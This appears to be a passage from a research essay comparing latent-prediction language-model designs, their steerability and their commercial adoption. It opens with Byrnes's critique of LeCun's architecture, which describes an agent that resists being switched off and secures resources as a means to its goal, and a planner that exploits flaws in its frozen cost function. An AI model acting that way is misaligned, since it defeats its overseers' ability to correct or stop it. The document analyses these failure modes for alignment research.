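Even the full design isn't safe by default. Byrnes (2023) objects in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the 2022 paper never specifies the cost function on which the design's safety depends. LeCun divides the cost module into a fixed intrinsic cost, which engineers write, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. His examples of intrinsic costs include hunger, pain, curiosity and social drives such as taking pleasure in human joy.

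Byrnes argues that the selfish drives make an agent harder to control. A robot designed to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. Removing hunger from the list of drives wouldn't help much, because an agent whose only goal is to design a better solar cell is also more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek resources and avoid interference.

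The social drives pose a different problem because nobody knows how to write them down. In one approach that Byrnes sketches, people rate video frames from the robot's camera on, for example, whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as the intrinsic cost. A scene of people kept in bed on a heroin drip, thanking the robot, might then get an excellent (low) score. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner searches for low scores, so it tends to find situations where the scores are wrong, as in the example of the 100 drafts.

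A commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's vectors as input, not raw video, and LeCun's paper supports this. Byrnes accepts that this might reduce the first problem but points out that a new one arises because the encoder keeps learning while the cost stays fixed. If the component that once signalled a missing backup comes to signal something else, the guardrail penalises the wrong thing. A cost attached to a hybrid's hidden states would have the same problem after fine-tuning, since Nam found that these states can drift considerably.

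LeCun's design has partial answers. He insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable and warns against letting other modules adjust it in complex ways, because that could make the safety guardrails hard to control. In his 2026 slides, he adds that when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, the agent should correct its world model or critic. That correction comes only after the agent has acted on the error. LeCun also treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, and argues that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's battery example doesn't depend on such a drive, because the robot seeks power only as a means to its assigned goal.

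LeCun and Byrnes disagree most about timing. LeCun's approach could work if engineers can find and repair bad cost functions while failures are still small. Byrnes expects the problem to be hard enough that researchers should tackle it before the rest of the research programme. He doesn't think it is impossible, since human brains sometimes produce kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes, and a comment under his post suggests training separate networks to translate predicted states into readable text.

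Byrnes also sees an advantage in keeping the world model and critic separate, which a hybrid does not do. Even if engineers cannot read the internals of either part, they know where each one is stored and what it does, so they can intervene in ways that a single undivided network does not allow.

### CoCoMix and its printed examples

Without a planner, steering is the main way to control a language model from inside. CoCoMix, described in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, builds the variables to be steered into the model. The method starts with GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-2's hidden states into 32,768 features, called concepts. For each position in the training text, it selects the four concepts that most influence GPT-2's next-token prediction.

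The new model learns to predict these concepts from its own hidden state, using a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.1. It then compresses the highest-scoring concepts into one vector and inserts that vector after the token's hidden state. The remaining layers can attend to the vector, so the model has a latent path at run time. A 1.38-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, although inserting the extra vectors takes more computation per token.

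The designers steered a 386-million-parameter version of the model by multiplying one concept's score by factors from −10 to 10. Given the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", the model wrote about a ticketing system when it wasn't steered. When they amplified a concept related to website addresses, it named Ticketmaster.com, and when they amplified a dollar concept, it quoted a price of $25.

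Other examples are less convincing. Amplifying a concept that represents months and years produced "by the end of the year" in an otherwise barely coherent passage. A phone concept worked on the ticket prompt, but on a prompt about concept modelling the model wrote about a relational database and never mentioned phones. An "aggressive tone" concept produced a mild expression of confusion. The designers give no success rate and no measure of how much steering harms the rest of the text.

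GPT-2 itself also wrote website addresses when steered through the same autoencoder. This shows that the new model learned concepts with similar meanings, but not that building the concepts into training gives better control than fitting an autoencoder afterwards.

In the 386-million-parameter model, changing about 1,900 of the concepts (5.8%) should have almost no effect, because they have almost no weight in the compressed vector. Suppressing a concept is also less reliable than adding one, because the original hidden state stays in the sequence and may carry the same information.

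In an ablation directly relevant to the hybrids, the designers replaced the named concepts with GPT-2's raw hidden state as the prediction target, and the 69-million-parameter model they tested did worse. They suspect that the raw state contains noise that the autoencoder filters out. Predicting the raw state would also have removed the labels that make steering convenient.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

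*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model that generates its blocks of text in order. The model takes its concepts from people's vocabulary rather than from another model's hidden states. The team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

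A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head. It splits the hidden state into a sum of parts for known concepts, unlabelled information and a remainder. Because the output head is linear, each token's score splits the same way. In simplified form, if $e_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, $\alpha_i$ its strength, $u$ the unlabelled part, $r$ the remainder and $W_y$ the output head's weights for token $y$, then

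$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e_i^\top W_y + u^\top W_y + r^\top W_y$$

If a legal concept adds 2.0 to the score of "court", setting the concept's strength to zero lowers that score by exactly 2.0. This exact control isn't possible in CoCoMix, because its concept vector passes through many more layers before it affects a token.

Changing $\alpha_i$ has an exact effect, but it has the same limits as any steering at the last layer, so more complex effects have to come from the model reading the tokens it has already written. Removing a concept may also leave part of its influence in place. For example, suppose the legal concept is $(1, 0)$, the unlabelled part is $(0, 1)$ and the weights for "court" are $(1, 1)$. The two parts are orthogonal, but both raise the score for "court", so deleting the concept only lowers it from 2 to 1.

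Madsen and colleagues report that larger models route more of their predictions through the concepts and less through the remainder, which should make this kind of edit more effective. They propose that developers repair a bad output by tracing it to its concepts, looking up similar training data and suppressing the responsible concept, without retraining. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The concept module accounts for 4% of its parameters. The module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow across three orders of magnitude of compute. Readable controls therefore needn't make a model much worse, at least up to this size.

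### Comparing the means of control

The experiments on LLM-JEPA, NextLat and LightMTP described earlier measured accuracy, speed and what information probes can recover, but not whether these models are easier to steer than ordinary ones. A matched comparison like the one suggested for probes could settle this if researchers also measured how often a steering direction works on new prompts and what else it changes.

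Whether a latent loss helps preserve safety training needs a separate test. Nam found that such a loss reduced forgetting, which suggests that a model might keep refusing dangerous requests after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. But he measured forgetting on Wikipedia text, and a model can predict that text as well as before while refusing fewer dangerous requests.

| Design | What an outsider can set | Evidence of control |
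|---|---|---|
| LeCun's planner | Costs of predicted states | Follows from the design if the predictions and costs are right |
| LLM-JEPA, NextLat, LightMTP | Hidden states, as in any language model | No advantage over ordinary training shown |
| NCP-ArchPreview | Codebook entries and their weights | Retraining them changed test scores, but nobody targeted a named concept |
| CoCoMix | Scores of GPT-2's features | Printed examples, some unconvincing |
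| Steerling-8B | Strengths of labelled concepts | Exact immediate effect on every token's score |

Steerling-8B has the most precise control of the token-generating models here, but suppressing a concept is still a poor substitute for a guardrail. An operator who suppressed a concept for deleting files might also stop the model from warning a user not to delete the backups. The model could still destroy the backups by overwriting their folder, using a command that has little to do with that concept. A guardrail in LeCun's sense would penalize the loss of the backups whichever command caused it, which requires the system to predict what each command will do.

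## Whether hybrids are the likely route to adoption

How much these limits on inspection and control matter depends on which designs developers put into widely used models. They could add a latent loss to a model that generates tokens (a hybrid), replace such models with systems that predict and plan mainly in latent space, or keep training on tokens alone. If large language models adopt latent prediction, they will most likely do so through hybrids, which require the least change. Whether developers will bother is less certain, because the gains on broad tests are small and ordinary token training is getting cheaper too.

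### What developers already train

Multi-token prediction is the closest current practice to these hybrids. According to *AngelSpec* (2026), a paper on speeding up deployed models, a growing number of production model families have adopted it. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the added modules as already shipping in frontier models and cites DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3's module passes a hidden vector forward, but its training target is a token, so it does not count as latent prediction. Its use does show that a developer will accept an extra loss and a removable module in a very expensive training run, at least when the module can later draft tokens.

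Latent losses have no comparable record. The Intern-NCP team calls the 8.9-billion-parameter NCP-ArchPreview the largest demonstration of a latent-space language model to date. DeepSeek-V3 has 75 times as many parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 2.6 times as many tokens. Even for text encoders, which don't generate text, Dinh and Vo note that latent prediction has not become a standard objective.

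Published models give an incomplete picture of adoption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training objectives of their leading models, so any of them could be using a latent loss without outsiders knowing. Even if a developer releases a model's weights, it can delete the predictor first, leaving an ordinary transformer, and outsiders would learn about the latent loss only if the developer disclosed it.

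### Cost, scale and gains

The table compares each hybrid with ordinary training of a similar model. If developers tested a design in several settings, the table gives the largest test and the most notable gain, which sometimes come from different experiments.

| Design | Largest test | Extra training cost | Change when the model runs | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-JEPA | 8B parameters, fine-tuning | 100% more compute, or 25% with most latent steps skipped | None | 14 points on regular expressions |
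| Semantic Tube Prediction | 8B, fine-tuning | Negligible | None | Same accuracy from a sixteenth of the examples |
| DLLM-JEPA | 8B, fine-tuning | 33% more compute | None | About 2 points on GSM8K |
| NextLat | 1.3B, 100 billion tokens | Up to 11% more time at horizon 2 | None, or faster drafting | Generation 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast |
| Future summary, reverse model | 8B, 1 trillion tokens | About 100% more compute | None | 2.7 points over six tests |
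| LightMTP | 1.4B, 10 billion tokens | About 4% more GPU time | None | 10 points on Countdown |
| HiLP | 1B, 100 billion tokens | 54% more time | None, or faster drafting | 2.6 points on HumanEval |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 8.9B, 5.8 trillion tokens | 6% more compute | The concept module always runs | 2.5 points over 26 benchmarks, then 0.6 |

The double-digit gains come from narrow tasks, and they mostly disappear on broader ones. LLM-JEPA's best result on HellaSwag was a gain of 1.1 points. NextLat raised the share of Countdown puzzles solved by 26 points but raised average accuracy on eight general benchmarks by only 0.4 points. LightMTP shows the same pattern. Czinczoll and colleagues also tried a version that predicts ten positions ahead. It had the highest average in their comparison on the 22 CORE benchmarks, at 40.6%, but ordinary training averaged 40.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.7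 points across five runs.

NCP-ArchPreview's gain shrank because the training changed, while the benchmarks stayed the same. Its lead over OLMo-3-7B in token loss also shrank, from 0.091 after the first stage to 0.027 after the second. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes three recipes for the second stage, each of which ended with a lower training loss and worse benchmark results than the one before. The team says a mismatch between the training data and the tests may explain this. A developer therefore can't assume that an early lead in training loss will last through to a finished product. The team has not yet trained the model on long texts, where it expects the compressed concept sequence to help most.

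The evidence is also thinnest for the hybrids that would be easiest to adopt. NextLat and LightMTP add little overhead and nothing to the final model, but their largest tests used only 100 billion and 10 billion tokens, respectively. The only hybrid in the table trained on several trillion tokens is the one whose latent path must stay in the model.

### Speed as a reason to adopt

Faster generation is probably a stronger commercial reason to adopt hybrids than higher accuracy. Developers pay for computation every time a model answers, and users notice when they have to wait, but few users would notice a half-point gain on a benchmark.

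*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes the trade-off in speculative decoding. Drafting pays off when the extra accepted tokens save more time than the drafts cost. Suppose the main model accepts each drafted token with probability $a$, independently of the others, until it rejects one. It always adds one token of its own, so a draft of $\gamma$ tokens produces on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{\gamma}$$

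tokens per round. With $a = 0.8$ and four drafted tokens, that is 3.36. If drafting and checking together take 1.2 times as long as one ordinary step, generation is 2.8 times as fast. With $a = 0.5$, the average falls to 1.94 tokens and the speed-up to 1.6.

NextLat's speedup of up to 3.3 times is relative to a model that does no drafting. A developer that already uses multi-token prediction would gain less by switching. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, NextLat was 1.9 times as fast on books, and 1.4 times as fast on code, as multi-token prediction trained at the same horizon. They list as a limitation that they did not test NextLat against DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which a large developer would be most likely to have. But they also kept the draft length fixed throughout each text, and a system that adjusted it could be faster still.

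Developers can also improve drafting without changing how they pretrain the main model. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* cites methods that turn a finished next-token model into a drafter without changing its architecture. *AngelSpec* addresses a weakness in the usual modules, which are trained to make one prediction from true tokens but then run repeatedly on their own outputs. It trains the same module over several steps of its own predictions to match the frozen main model's token probabilities at each step. The same problem limits long drafts in NextLat, but *AngelSpec* addresses it with token targets.

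Latent prediction can speed up generation without changing the main model. Teoh and colleagues describe earlier drafters that learned to predict the hidden features of a frozen language model. The demand for speed is therefore a good reason to expect better drafters, but a weaker reason to expect a latent loss in pretraining.

### What a developer would keep, and what it would have to tune

The best argument for hybrids is that a developer can keep using nearly everything it has, including its text, training software and benchmarks. Most designs also let the developer delete the added part if it doesn't help.

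NextLat could fit existing practice even more closely. To scale it up, Teoh and colleagues propose replacing their small network with DeepSeek-V3's multi-token module, limiting its attention to the last few positions and training its output to match the main model's next hidden state. A developer that already trains such a module would mostly need to change the module's training target and attention window. Teoh and colleagues also suggest trying NextLat as a fine-tuning loss on finished models, which would take much less compute as a first test than pretraining.

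A developer could also use a latent loss and a multi-token loss together, as the Intern-NCP team did in their 3-billion-parameter comparison.

The need for paired data is less of an obstacle in software than elsewhere. Huang and colleagues give the example of a bug report and the code change that fixes it, and large code repositories contain many such pairs. For most other text, a developer would have to create the pairs or use a design that doesn't need them, such as Semantic Tube Prediction or Nam's DLLM-JEPA.

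Designs that keep their latent path can also be adapted to new subjects with higher training throughput and less memory. In Intern-NCP's adaptation tests, training only the codebooks and prediction heads processed 15,632 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 10,400 for LoRA and 7,739 for full training. It used 32% of the GPU's memory, while LoRA used 49% and full training used 90%. A company that maintains many specialised versions of one model might value this more than a small gain in accuracy, but it would need software that can run a non-standard architecture.

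The main argument against hybrids, apart from their small gains, is the compute needed to find settings that work. LLM-JEPA adds two settings, the weight $\lambda$ and the number of predictor tokens, and Huang and colleagues found that the best combination could lie anywhere in their grid. Testing all 20 combinations with five random seeds takes 100 runs, which is practical when fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters but not when pretraining a large one.

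Useful values of $\lambda$ also vary widely. On one question-answering dataset, LLM-JEPA kept improving as Huang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 1,024. For Semantic Tube Prediction on regular expressions, the best value was 0.02. Both losses are one minus a cosine, so a difference in units doesn't explain the gap. A developer therefore has little basis for guessing the right value for a new model.

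NextLat's hidden-state loss changed differently during training depending on the optimiser. Teoh and colleagues do not know whether a larger model would still need the loss on token distributions or any prediction beyond the next state. They chose most of the design details using small models, so a large developer would have to repeat much of that work before risking a full training run.

### Cheaper training on tokens

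Next-token training is hard to displace partly because it is convenient. Czinczoll and colleagues point out that it needs only raw text, computes a loss at every position in one pass, and improves predictably as models grow. Researchers are also still finding ways to make it more efficient.

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, from the company Nous Research, is a good example. For the first part of training, the method averages the embeddings of several neighbouring tokens into one vector. With groups of four, the model receives a single vector for "Thanks for all the" and must predict which tokens are in the next group, "fish and chips last", regardless of their order. One step of computation therefore covers four times as much text. The model then predicts one token at a time for the rest of training and has no added parts when finished.

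Nous Research tested this on a model with 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token. The new method took 4,768 GPU-hours, compared with 12,311 for ordinary training, and reached a slightly lower final loss (2.236 against 2.252). The resulting model also scored slightly higher on general benchmarks, including MMLU (39.0% against 37.4%). The saving in GPU-hours is larger than any saving a hybrid in the table has shown in pretraining at a similar size.

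Saving computation this way requires more text. The run that used less computation processed 2 trillion tokens, while the ordinary one processed 1.05 trillion. When both methods were used to train 3-billion-parameter models on the same 105 billion tokens, ordinary training reached a lower loss (2.640 against 2.676) but took two and a half times as long. The difference in GPU-hours is clear, but the small differences in loss and benchmark scores are uncertain because Nous Research did not repeat its runs with different seeds.

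Which approach looks better depends on whether a developer is shorter of data or computation. Mahajan and colleagues use twice the computation to learn more from the same text, because they think data is becoming the scarcer resource. Token superposition uses more text to save computation. Nous Research considers the two kinds of method complementary and suggests combining them, so progress in token training does not rule out a latent loss, though it does raise the standard a latent loss has to beat. A fair test would compare a hybrid with the best available token training, using the same amount of computation, but most of the experiments so far use plain next-token training as the baseline.

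### Leaving language models behind

LeCun wants a larger change than any hybrid makes, and AMI Labs intends to build systems around the kind of planning he proposes. A hybrid adds a latent loss but keeps the text generator, which on this view is the part that most needs replacing.

Wyatt and colleagues make a similar case against token prediction from text alone. They argue that choosing one token at a time favours continuations that look good locally, and that small early mistakes build up over a long text. They also consider tokens the wrong unit, since a token is smaller than an idea but larger than a letter. A model may need hundreds of steps to express a simple thought and still miscount the letters in a word. In their view, these problems come from the training objective, so more data and larger models won't remove them.

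Their own evidence is also consistent with the opposite conclusion. They cite studies in which ordinary language models had internal features for people, places and other concepts that span several tokens. If next-token training already produces such features, a developer may only need better ways to use them. Models that reason in writing can also draft, check and revise an answer before replying. That helps with several of the failures in the survey, such as miscounting the words in their own responses, and requires no latent target. People who expect token models to keep improving can cite this as well as cheaper training.

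The Large Concept Model (2024) is closer to a latent-first system for text, since it predicts a vector for the next sentence in a space defined by a separate encoder. A developer using this approach would have to build or adopt that encoder, and could not simply continue training an existing language model with one more loss. Hybrids avoid this extra work, which is a large part of their appeal.

LeCun's argument is strongest outside text, since he places the main difficulty in video. AMI Labs could therefore succeed with robots or other physical systems while language models continue to train on tokens. A language model could also handle instructions while a separate world model evaluates plans. Neither case would require a latent loss inside the language model.

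### What the easiest versions would change

The latent losses that are easiest to adopt change the running model least. If a developer trains with one and then deletes the predictor, the model has no new hidden route for long reasoning, but also no new cost function or guardrail that an outsider could set. A drafter trained on a frozen model changes even less, because the main model's hidden states stay the same and existing probes still work.

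The designs that could offer more control, such as NCP-ArchPreview and LeCun's planner, require more work from developers and do more of their computation in latent space. Commercial adoption of hybrids may not bring the control LeCun describes, because the cheapest versions leave out the planner.

Commercial pressure could still make a design with a removable latent predictor more opaque over time, because a developer that adopts the predictor for speed has a reason to keep it after training and to check its drafts less strictly.
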